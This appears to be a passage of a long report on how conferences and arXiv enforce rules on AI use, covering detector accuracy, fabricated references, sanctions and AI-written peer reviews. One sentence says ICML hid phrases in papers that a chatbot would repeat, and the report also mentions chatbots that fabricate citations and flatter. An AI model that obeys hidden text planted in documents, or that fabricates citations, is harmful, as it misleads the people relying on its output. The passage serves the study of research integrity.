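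Finally, the chairs took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 alter it in various ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden edits and none of the permitted ones, and it never flagged a passage of which AI had written a fifth or less. The chairs acknowledge that they had only ten samples. If Pangram wrongly flagged one permitted edit in four, it would still flag none out of ten about 6 percent of the time.

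The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4 percent of all submissions, and ordinarily allowed no appeal. They asked for evidence that another 123 papers complied with the rule.

| Pangram score | Further evidence | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Desk rejection |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another paper desk-rejected | 79 | Desk rejection |
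| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 | Desk rejection |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Desk rejection unless the authors prove compliance |

The post's tables give different counts of submissions that scored 90 percent or above. One table has 12.7 percent of submissions in that range with 100-word windows, which would be about 123 papers, while the table of decisions has 77. The chairs do not explain the difference.

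### How likely is it that a flagged paper broke the rule?

Let *b* be the share of submissions that break the rule, *s* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the false positive rate. Correctly flagged papers then make up *sb* of all submissions. Compliant papers make up 1 − *b*, so wrongly flagged ones make up *f*(1 − *b*). The chance that a flagged paper broke the rule is the correct flags divided by all flags:

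*P* = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 papers break the rule and the detector catches 180 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it also flags about one of the 800 compliant papers, so 99.6 percent of the flagged papers broke the rule. With a rate of 5 percent, it flags 40 compliant papers and that share falls to 82 percent, so nearly one in five rejections based on a flag would be wrong.

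| Share of papers that break the rule | False positive rate 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 48% | 15% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 96% | 82% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

These figures are for a detector that catches 90 percent of violators. The same detector can work well at a venue where many authors cheat and do a lot of harm at one where almost nobody does.

The false positive rate a venue needs for the formula is the share of compliant papers that the detector flags, including papers that AI polished within the limits. Detector companies usually advertise a different rate, which is how often their software flags purely human writing. If AI had polished half of the compliant papers within the limits, and the detector flagged one in ten of those, the venue's rate would be 5 percent even if the detector never flagged purely human writing.

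In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Among abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64 percent of the improved versions, and GPTZero flagged none of the originals but 38 percent of the improved versions. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80 percent of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 49 percent. Karr and colleagues treat this as light editing, but their prompt asked the model to rewrite the abstract and did not limit it to grammar. The NeurIPS chairs would probably have called some of these edits borderline. The results are therefore compatible with the chairs' clean result for proofreading, but they show that how often a detector wrongly flags a paper depends heavily on where a venue draws the line between copy-editing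 and rewriting.

If a fifth of the NeurIPS submissions broke the rule, about 775 complied. A false positive rate of 0.1 percent would mean about one wrongly flagged paper, and 5 percent would mean about 39. The high thresholds made mistakes less likely, because a paper scored 90 percent only if Pangram flagged nearly all of its windows, so a few scattered errors would not have been enough. But errors may cluster within a paper, since an author tends to write or polish the whole paper in the same style.

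Clustering also weakens the evidence from a second flag. If Pangram misreads someone's style in one paper, it will probably misread that person's other papers too. The 22 papers rejected at 50 percent raise a different problem, because an author who truthfully denied using AI would have faced a lower threshold than one who admitted using it. The FAccT papers from 2022 suggest that a human-written paper rarely scores that high, but a high score proves that a denial was a lie only if the detector is right.

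### Recent tests of detectors

Independent researchers have largely confirmed that the leading detectors seldom flag untouched human text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran 5,000 abstracts from a journal's 2009 to 2018 issues through the version of Pangram that NeurIPS used, and it flagged one. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors in June 2026 on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that the newer Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

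The share of violators that detectors catch varies much more. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts each, then tested Pangram on 400 rewrites from each version. Pangram missed 6.5 percent of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. To see why, the researchers trained their own detectors and set them to flag 1 percent of human abstracts. A detector trained on a company's earlier models usually caught most of the next model's rewrites, but it could fail suddenly when a new generation used different vocabulary. The detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

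One detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged about 1 percent of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught nearly everything, but it wrongly flagged 12 percent of human abstracts because each detector added its own mistakes. A venue would need to repeat such tests whenever the detector or a popular model changes. On 30 September 2026, less than four months after the chairs announced their decisions, Pangram retired the version that NeurIPS had used.

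Authors can also evade detection on purpose. Epoch AI had three leading models write passages from a simple prompt, and Pangram caught all 297. When Epoch AI gave the models five samples of a scientist's writing to imitate, Pangram missed 25 percent of the passages and GPTZero 24 percent. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a commercial tool that rewrites text to evade detectors, and more than 96 percent escaped both detectors. They did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made sense.

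A detector can miss most violators and still rarely flag compliant authors. If a fifth of papers broke the rule and the false positive rate were 0.1 percent, a detector that caught only 20 percent of violators would still be right about 98 percent of the papers it flagged. The unfairness is among violators, because a detector catches those who paste in a chatbot's first answer and misses those who take trouble to hide their use of one.

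A venue can at least decide in advance how many false accusations it will tolerate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, proposes a "policy cap", where an institution sets a maximum false positive rate, such as 0.5 percent, and compares how much AI text each detector catches without exceeding that rate. According to Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, Pangram did best by this standard. The audit covered reviews, news articles, novels and résumés but no scientific papers, so a journal would have to repeat the comparison on its own submissions, including some that AI had edited in ways its rules allow.

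### Authors who write in a second language

Detectors first became notorious for unfairness because they misjudged English learners' writing. In 2023, researchers ran seven popular detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. The detectors labelled more than half of these essays AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The essays that every detector misjudged used more predictable language. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary, the detectors wrongly flagged fewer essays, so using AI could help a learner avoid being flagged.

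Some free detectors still do badly. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing company, where one of the researchers works. On manuscripts written before ChatGPT's release, the false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Professional editing by humans raised one detector's rate from 25 to 32 percent and lowered another's from 17 to 8. They did not test Pangram or GPTZero, so we can infer little about the NeurIPS decisions from their results. But a journal that picked a free detector without testing it could accuse nearly everyone.

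The evidence that Pangram treats non-native English writers fairly comes mainly from its maker, which reports no false positives on 25,996 student essays, some of them by English learners. Epoch AI, Nakajima and Mizuno, and Karr and colleagues did not compare native with non-native authors. Text length may also matter. Turnitin, which sells a rival detector, found a significant gap between the two groups only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). NeurIPS judged 100-word windows but combined many of them into each score.

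AI translation also makes fair enforcement difficult. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations among the texts the software is not meant to judge. The NeurIPS chairs, who used an earlier version, classed translation as borderline permissible. An author who drafts an argument in Korean and has a chatbot translate it has done the thinking and the writing, but the chatbot produced the submitted English. A venue that wants to allow this can't rely on a detector to distinguish such a paper from one that a chatbot wrote from scratch.

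### Critics and the burden of proof

An AI-text detector gives only a score, which leaves an accused author with nothing specific to rebut. A plagiarism checker identifies the copied passage, so an editor can compare it with the source.

Critics also distrust how companies test their products. Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, objects that some of Pangram's case studies report only missed AI text and others only false accusations. Any detector can reduce one kind of error by making more of the other, so readers need both figures from the same test. Bender also finds perfect results suspicious, since they can mean that the training data included the test material. Independent tests have answered much of this criticism for untouched human writing, but not for text that AI has edited. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth accepted, after consulting independent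 researchers, that Pangram is accurate on fully AI-generated text, but still doubts that company error rates hold in real use.

The lack of an appeal for the 178 rejected papers is harder to defend. Some authors may have been able to prove they had followed the rule, and without appeals the chairs could not learn how often they were wrong. A year earlier, the same track had checked each desk rejection in two independent passes and was considering a public appeals process, according to NeurIPS.

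For the other 123 papers, authors had until 15 June, less than two weeks, to share an online version history. They had to identify the draft before AI editing, the draft just after it and the final paper, and show that AI had added no new substance and that humans had checked the result. But the rule they submitted under had asked for a statement about AI use, not for saved drafts, and someone who wrote the paper offline might have had no history to share. An author who had used no AI would have had no draft "before AI" to identify, although the chairs were willing to consider other well-founded evidence.

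The chairs reply that authors who use AI heavily but responsibly often look the same as those who break the rule. They argue that heavy users create this doubt and should keep records that can settle it, so that the burden doesn't fall on the research community. The chairs also say they set their thresholds conservatively, and they accept that some borderline cases are unavoidable.

This is a reasonable way to divide the work between reviewers and authors who chose to use AI, since an author can save drafts with almost no effort, while a stranger would need hours to work out how a paper was written. It is a poor answer to an author who did nothing to raise doubt and was flagged by mistake. It would also be fairer if the venue told authors before they started writing that they might need to show their drafts. The chairs expect such records to become standard in future years. NeurIPS does not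 appear to have published how many of the 123 appealed or how many succeeded. Those figures would have been some of the best available evidence of how often the detector was wrong.

### Detectors as advice at ICLR

ICLR used AI-text detectors for its 2026 conference but left decisions to people. The organisers ran two detectors on all 75,000-plus reviews and emailed area chairs about any review that both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. ICLR asked the area chairs to treat this as one sign of a poor review, like extreme brevity. It removed reviewers from the pool if area chairs repeatedly reported them for poor reviews, but a reviewer who had used AI to word a sound judgment was unlikely to be penalised.

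At this scale, even a very accurate detector would wrongly flag many people's work. In its own analysis, Pangram classed 21 percent of the ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*. Of more than 10,000 reviews from 2022, it had marked none as fully AI-generated and 12 as AI-edited. If it falsely flagged one in 1,000 of the roughly 60,000 other reviews, a conference that punished every flag would wrongly punish about 60 reviews.

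Requiring two detectors to agree reduces such mistakes. If each wrongly flagged 1 percent of human reviews and their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly flag only one in 10,000. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the same unusual style may fool both. Requiring agreement also lets more AI text through. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classed as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. A rule that required both would have dropped more than a fifth of Pangram's flags.

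When conferences use detectors only as advice, enforcement depends on each area chair. Some may ignore the emails, and others may mark down a good review because of an email. ICLR's account does not give the number of flagged reviews or removed reviewers, so outsiders can't tell whether the advice improved anything. ICML obtained stronger evidence against reviewers by hiding phrases in papers that a chatbot would repeat.

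### Asking authors about their papers

Editors can also question authors, which doesn't require a detector. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, a co-editor-in-chief of the machine-learning journal TMLR, chose ten submissions that were due for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk first. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the results in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026). One paper's authors withdrew it, another author was too busy, and a third missed the appointment. Shah interviewed the other seven papers' authors. For three of those papers, they could not answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol meant. The journal rejected all ten.

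Because Shah picked papers that were already heading for rejection, the trial can't show how common such authors are. It also doesn't show how honest authors would do, especially if they are nervous or speak little English. But a half-hour interview about each of the 123 doubtful NeurIPS papers would have taken about 60 hours in total, which a team of chairs could manage, and would have given authors without saved drafts a way to defend themselves. Because an interview tests whether authors understand their paper, not who wrote it, someone who had mastered every line of a chatbot's text would pass. Interviews therefore couldn't reliably enforce the NeurIPS rule, but they would work for a venue that only requires a person to answer for the content.

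## Does punishing fabricated references work?

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Unlike an AI-text detector's result, it gives a venue a specific fault that the accused author can look up and dispute. Anyone with a search engine can check a reference without knowing the field. Retraction Watch (2026), a blog that tracks withdrawn papers, quotes Waite, a hospital librarian who found a "preposterous number" of fabricated references in a Springer journal article that had presumably passed some kind of review.

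Language models usually build fabricated references out of real details. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) includes one that credits a psychologist and her co-authors with a review of single-session therapy. The article doesn't exist, but she has published on that subject with those co-authors, the journal is real, and the volume number fits the year.

A fabricated reference shows that the authors cited something they had not read and that none of them checked the reference list, but not that the results are wrong. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), the economist Jim Miller compares the offence to driving 3 mph over the speed limit. The biologist David Sanders asks why anyone should trust authors with their data if they can't be bothered with their references.

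Miller's view fits some cases. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a paper in a dental journal had cited him for a *Nature* paper he had never written, with a title similar to that of one of his preprints. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that the reference was a chatbot's suggestion that had slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. The journal printed a correction.

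On average, though, the evidence supports Sanders. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators don't systematically check references, so they mostly rejected these papers for other faults.

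### How ICLR checked 19,525 submissions

ICLR treats a fabricated reference as a breach of its code of ethics, so a single one is enough for rejection. For the 2026 conference, software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It flagged many genuine works, such as foreign-language papers cited under English translations of their titles. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references by hand, and the program chairs checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The chairs desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and let authors appeal.

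GPTZero, the detector company, worked with the organisers. It screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000, according to Naddaf and Quill. Checking every flagged citation three times, at five minutes per check, would take 2,250 hours. The conference's 76,139 reviews took about 380,000 hours at the median of five hours each, so the reference check would have added less than 1 percent to the work.

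ICLR has not published how many papers it rejected for their references. The program chairs told Naddaf and Quill that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations but declined to say how many of these they had rejected. ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions for all causes, or 4 percent, so it can't have rejected more than that for their references. At least 220 of the flagged papers must have been cleared or withdrawn.

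An early estimate was far higher. GPTZero reported fabricated references in 50 of the first 300 submissions it scanned, a rate that would mean more than 3,200 such submissions across the conference. The later count of flagged manuscripts suggests that those 300 were not typical.

The check kept bad references out of the proceedings but probably saved reviewers little time. Some of the 50 papers GPTZero flagged had average ratings of 8 out of 10, so reviewers had already read them and missed the fabrication.

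The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language technology, checked even later. ACL found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for its 2026 conference, and rejected them all. Its reviewers had caught other cases earlier, but the organisers ran software on the accepted papers only once authors' names no longer needed to be hidden. ACL later let the authors resubmit through the normal process, so the penalty was mainly a delay. A check at submission would have imposed the same penalty before anyone reviewed the papers or booked travel.

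### Why people have to confirm every case

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 with problems, including wrong authors, wrong identifiers and invented works.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
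|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Even a much lower error rate would affect many papers. ICLR submissions averaged about 36 references. At that length, a tool that wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine references would flag at least one in about 30 percent of papers whose references were all genuine, assuming its errors were independent.

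Hand-checking fixes most of these mistakes but doesn't settle every case. Naddaf and Quill describe how *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious papers from a sample of more than 4,000. The reporters confirmed that 65 papers had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, and found that the references in 22 were genuine. They could not decide about the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English. A venue that punishes only confirmed fabrications has to let such papers through, while one that also punishes unresolved cases risks penalising authors for citing literature that databases cover poorly.

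### arXiv suspends authors for a year

ICLR and ACL punished the paper. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich announced, in a statement reproduced by 404 Media, that arXiv would also suspend authors for one year when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they left a language model's output unchecked. His examples were fabricated references, a chatbot's offer to revise its summary, and a note telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers. Polished prose that merely sounds like AI does not count, so arXiv avoids the disputes that detectors cause.

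According to CERN Courier, software flags suspect papers before they appear, and readers can file complaints about papers that got through. TechSpot reports that moderators must verify the evidence before arXiv imposes a penalty, and that authors can appeal.

A fabricated reference doesn't prove that AI was involved, since people invented references before chatbots existed. ACL avoided this problem by penalising non-existent references whether a person or a model wrote them, and arXiv could do the same without any disadvantage.

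Researchers worried more about what followed the one-year suspension than about the suspension itself. Dietterich said that afterwards authors could post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had already accepted. The blog Economist Writing Every Day pointed out that this amounted to a lifetime ban on posting preprints, since preprints come before peer review. In July Sigurdsson described a milder rule to CERN Courier. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, and it typically lifts the requirement after three such papers. The milder rule is easier to defend because the offence may result from brief carelessness. As the librarian Aaron Tay noted, Dietterich had made the announcement on the social network X instead of a formal arXiv page, so authors could easily have missed the details.

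### Making every co-author answer

arXiv typically holds all of a paper's authors jointly responsible for its content, provided they agreed to be listed. This gives each of them a reason to make sure that somebody has checked the references. Without it, a professor could leave the risk to a student and keep the credit.

Miller objects that economics papers pass back and forth between many co-authors, which introduces errors, and that some authors' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour. But one co-author or a research assistant can check the references for everyone, and at a minute each, 36 references take little more than half an hour. Zhao and colleagues found fewer fabricated references in papers by larger teams, which suggests that co-authors catch some of them, though larger teams may simply use AI differently.

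People who write with many others face a higher risk of suspension. Suppose that 1 percent of papers lead to a suspension. Someone who signs one paper a year has a 1 percent risk, while someone who signs 20 has a risk of about 18 percent, even if they never worked on the reference lists. A doctoral student suspended for a collaborator's mistake could also be barred from posting preprints for a year, just when they need a job.

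arXiv makes an exception for teams of thousands, such as those in particle physics. It lets the collaboration identify and discipline the member who posted without clearance, although arXiv may suspend that person too. A group of five gets no such investigation. arXiv could offer small groups something similar by suspending only the person responsible when saved drafts or messages make that clear.

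### Can arXiv enforce it?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that punishing fabricated references works. He argues in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) that judging thousands of cases and their appeals would be a heavy burden for arXiv, while punishing only a few would leave authors with little to fear.

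Zhao and colleagues estimate that the share of arXiv papers with a small proportion of untraceable references had risen by 3.6 percentage points by 2025. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, and 3.6% of those would be about 1,450 papers. If each took moderators half an hour, including appeals, they would need 725 hours a month. Moderators usually spend a minute on each submission, or about 670 hours for that month, so full enforcement would roughly double their work.

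Partial enforcement can deter some people. Suppose that checking the references takes an hour, that 4 percent of unchecked papers contain a fake one, and that arXiv catches one in ten of those. An author who never checks will be suspended once every 250 papers on average. Checking is worth the hour only if the author would lose more than 250 hours of work to a suspension. A physicist whose colleagues read everything on arXiv may well expect to lose that much, but a newcomer who wants to post one paper will not. Newcomers are a large part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors on arXiv papers with fabricated references had published 62 percent fewer earlier papers than senior authors on comparable papers.

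Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, told *Nature* that banned researchers will go elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to post their work, and that platforms need to act together. Publishers don't yet agree even on how to handle a single paper with fabricated references. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws such submissions, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions.

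arXiv has used the penalty. In October 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet relaying a *Nature* report, wrote that the server had banned a group of authors in May over fabricated references. It gave no number, and without one nobody can work out an author's chance of being caught.

### Have the penalties lowered the rate?

Every measured series rises, but they all end before arXiv announced its penalty.

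| Papers | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-access biomedical papers | Papers with a fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 (2023) | 1 in 277 (early 2026) |
| Three language-technology conferences | Papers with a suspected fabricated reference | 0.3% (2024) | 2.6% (2025) |
| A computing education conference, SIGCSE TS | Confirmed fabricated references | 3 (2025) | 17 (2026) |
| arXiv preprints | Share of references, above the level before ChatGPT | About 0 (2022) | 0.39% (August 2025) |

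The biomedical figures come from an audit in *The Lancet* led by Maxim Topaz, which Retraction Watch summarises in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The conference data come from *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), and the computing education counts from *Testing Our Foundations* (2026). In the computing education study, software flagged 464 references as suspicious, and the researchers could confirm only 30 as fabricated.

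The trend in fabricated references is clearer than how common they are. Topaz's figures imply that about one in 12,000 of the references his team checked in 2025 papers was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues, who looked at the same archive of biomedical papers, estimated one in 370 by August 2025, about thirty times the rate. Topaz's team checked only references that carried a standard identifier, and it estimated how many of the references it flagged were really fabricated but not how many fakes it missed. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of titles they couldn't find and subtracted the equivalent share from before ChatGPT. This method catches more fakes, but it would also count genuine sources that had become harder to trace for other reasons.

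Errors in extracting references can far outnumber real fabrications. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier figure of 17 percent for surveys of AI research and replaced it with 0.14 percent, after a new audit that took the references from the papers' source files.

Conferences offer a rough early test of deterrence, and the results are discouraging. Sakai and colleagues found more than 100 papers with fabricated references in the main programme and a companion volume of EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference. ACL found more than 100 among its accepted papers in 2026, although it had a clear policy and had already rejected other submissions for the same fault. The two checks used different methods, and many authors may not have known how strictly ACL would act. A fair test would apply one method to papers submitted to the same conference before and after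 its first mass rejection. ICLR could do this with its 2027 submissions.

Checks remove fabricated references, whether or not they deter anyone. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a checker, told Naddaf and Quill that it flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3 percent of the fabricated references in a set of biology preprints remained in the journal versions. Both findings may be right, because Zhao and colleagues traced only preprints that journals went on to publish, which excludes any papers that editors rejected over their references.

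### When authors run the same check

Miller predicts that fabricated references will disappear within a few years or even months. Zhao and colleagues found that they were still rising in 2025, even as AI tools gained web search. But models have improved a great deal since then, and authors can now run the same checks as the venues. CheckIfExist is free software, and the French research agency CNRS gives its scientists a similar tool.

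If authors do check their references, readers will waste less time looking for papers that don't exist, but venues will lose a way to find careless work. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 submissions are unsound and 50 of those contain a fabricated reference. A venue that checks can reject the 50 at once and leave 150 for reviewers to find. If authors run a checker first and only 5 submissions still contain a fabricated reference, reviewers have to find 195. The venue would record a 90 percent fall in submissions with fabricated references, although 200 would still be unsound.

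The databases are also becoming less reliable as a test of whether a reference is real. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for papers that don't exist. Their method accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so a fake that enough authors copied would pass.

Sigurdsson told CERN Courier that arXiv has plenty of possible countermeasures. The difficulty is that they take work to test and deploy but have a "short useful lifetime", because AI tools change and authors adapt. According to 澎湃新闻, Dietterich said in October that arXiv was testing moderation tools based on language models but was still far from using them.

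*From existence checking to semantic auditing* points out that citations give credit and also let readers verify claims. Citing a real paper for something it does not say defeats that second purpose, and existence checks do not catch it. Miller, who is lenient about invented references, considers this much worse than inventing one, and Zhao and colleagues believe it is also more common and harder to detect. At ten minutes per source, checking whether 36 references support the claims attached to them would take six hours, longer than the median review.

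## How did venues keep reviewers from handing the work to AI?

A reviewer has to read a paper to notice that a real source doesn't support the claim attached to it, and a chatbot makes it easy to skip the reading. Many reviewers were also short of time. ICLR, which needed 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, gave reviewers five papers each and two weeks to review them, according to Plagiarism Today. At the median of five hours per review, that is 25 hours of unpaid work on top of a job.

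Conferences had to find more reviewers and make sure they did the thinking themselves. These aims conflict because the quickest way to get more reviewers is to draft people who would rather not review.

### Making authors review

Reciprocal reviewing requires some authors to review. For its 2026 conference, ICML required each submission to name a qualified author who would review, and one person could fill that role for at most two papers. Anyone with four or more submissions had to review in any case.

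ICML required reviewers to have the research experience of a second-year graduate student and to be a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers in the field. A paper was exempt if none of its authors qualified, or if all those who did were already covering two papers or serving as organisers or area chairs. Each reviewer could expect five or six papers, and ICML allowed no reduced loads.

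These rules don't supply enough reviews by themselves. If each paper needs four reviews, an author who covers two papers writes only five or six of the eight needed. Exempt papers need reviews but supply none, so volunteers and authors who cover a single paper have to provide the rest. CVPR went further in 2025 by requiring every qualified author of every submission to review, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*, a notice from the reviewing system that ACL's conferences share.

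Wider recruitment has drawbacks too. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, and its program chairs say that recruiting at this scale brings in less experienced people and makes decisions noisier. They also saw reviewers raise their scores just to end an exchange with authors, then stay silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. Requiring reviewers to take part doesn't ensure that they engage seriously.

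### Rejecting a negligent reviewer's papers

Conference reviewers are unpaid, so organisers enforce the rules by threatening to reject reviewers' own papers. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lets organisers reject everything a reviewer has submitted, whatever its merit, if the reviewer misses deadlines, writes poor reviews or breaks the policy on AI.

Conferences used this power sparingly at first. CVPR rejected 19 papers in 2025 that it would otherwise have accepted, according to ACL Rolling Review. NeurIPS reversed decisions on 11 papers that year because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. NeurIPS had more than 20,000 reviewers, so this was about one case per 1,900 reviewers. The penalty could therefore deter only people who overestimated the risk or dreaded the embarrassment.

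NeurIPS also had a milder penalty for late reviewers, who could not see the reviews of their own papers until they had finished reviewing. This encourages reviewers to finish on time, but one in a hurry can do so by pasting in a chatbot's answer.

NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* extends both penalties to area chairs in a 2026 pilot. An area chair writes a meta-review, which weighs the reviewers' reports and recommends a decision. Area chairs who are also authors cannot see the reviews of their own papers until they have submitted all their meta-reviews. The block also covers their co-authors and can last until two days before the end of the period for replying to reviews, which was scheduled for 22 to 27 July. A co-author could therefore lose more than half of that period because an area chair was late.

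NeurIPS may reject the papers of an area chair who does very poor work, or ban that person from future conferences. Senior area chairs first try to help, and the scientific integrity chair and ethics board review the case. This is slower than an automatic penalty but less likely to punish someone who was ill or had reviewers who never answered. NeurIPS calls its 2025 scheme for reviewers successful but gives no figures for late or poor reviews before and after it.

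Some conferences reward good reviewers as well. Agarwal and colleagues, ICML's program chairs, promised free registration to the top quarter.

### How many reviews does AI write?

The most detailed count of AI-generated reviews comes from Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector. After ICLR authors complained about reviews that looked machine-written, Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a bounty for an analysis. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran the company's EditLens model on all the reviews. The model sorts text into five classes, from fully human-written through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews.

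EditLens classed none of ICLR's 2022 reviews as fully AI-generated, so false alarms on purely human writing can't explain this result. A bigger worry is that it may have classed reviews merely polished with AI as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to improve their wording with AI if they disclosed it, and some of the 15,899 reviews may have started as a person's own notes.

Emi argues that many of these reviewers also let AI judge the paper. If they had used it only for wording, AI-written and human reviews should have the same average score, but Plagiarism Today reports averages of 4.4 for AI-written reviews and 4.1 for human ones. The gap fits Emi's explanation that chatbots tend to flatter, but it could also arise if lenient or less expert reviewers use AI most. Simple comparisons need care here. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), which examined more than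 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences, treats a pattern linking AI-assisted reviews to AI-assisted papers as only an initial observation.

AI use was already common two years earlier. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar et al., 2025) cites an estimate that at least 15.8 percent of reviews for ICLR 2024 had some AI help. That figure and the 2026 one come from different methods, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

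AI-generated reviews were also longer, and Emi says they contained little of substance. One author reported getting 40 AI-generated questions from a single reviewer. Liu's *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026* describes a review that listed more than twenty weaknesses, several factually wrong and others too vague to refute, though Liu could not prove that AI wrote it. A reviewer can now add an objection in almost no time, while the authors may need a paragraph to answer it.

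ICLR asked authors to report such reviews confidentially. Complaints will catch careless reviews that recommend rejection more often than those that recommend acceptance, because authors have little reason to report a favorable review.

### What reviewers may do with AI

Venues restrict AI in reviewing for two reasons, and each calls for different rules. The first is that authors submit unpublished work expecting reviewers to keep it confidential, and a reviewer who uploads it to a chatbot gives it to a company that may store it or train on it. The second is that authors want a person to judge their work. Running a model on the reviewer's own computer solves the first problem but not the second.

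ICLR warned reviewers that they could lose all their submissions if they breached confidentiality by using a language model. NeurIPS banned all AI use by reviewers in its 2026 evaluations and datasets track, citing confidentiality and the lack of settled good practice. Its main track let consenting reviewers use AI in an experiment described in NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment*. CVPR classifies reviews that AI wrote or substantially assisted as irresponsible, as it does generic reviews.

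Many journals also prohibit reviewers from generating their reviews with AI, according to Rao and colleagues. Some funders do too. The US National Institutes of Health bans reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them.

| Venue, 2026 | What reviewers may do with AI | How organisers look for breaches |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Improve wording, if they disclose it and keep the paper confidential | Two detectors, then area chairs |
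| ICML, Policy A | Nothing | Hidden phrases, then a check by hand |
| ICML, Policy B | Understand the paper, find related work and polish the review | Reports, invented content and poor reviews |
| NeurIPS, evaluations and datasets | Nothing | A closer look at poor reviews |

A ban on AI-written reviews is simple to state, but a venue that investigates only poor reviews will miss competent ones written by AI. A rule that lets reviewers use AI to polish their writing is harder to enforce with a detector than a ban.

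### ICML let reviewers choose

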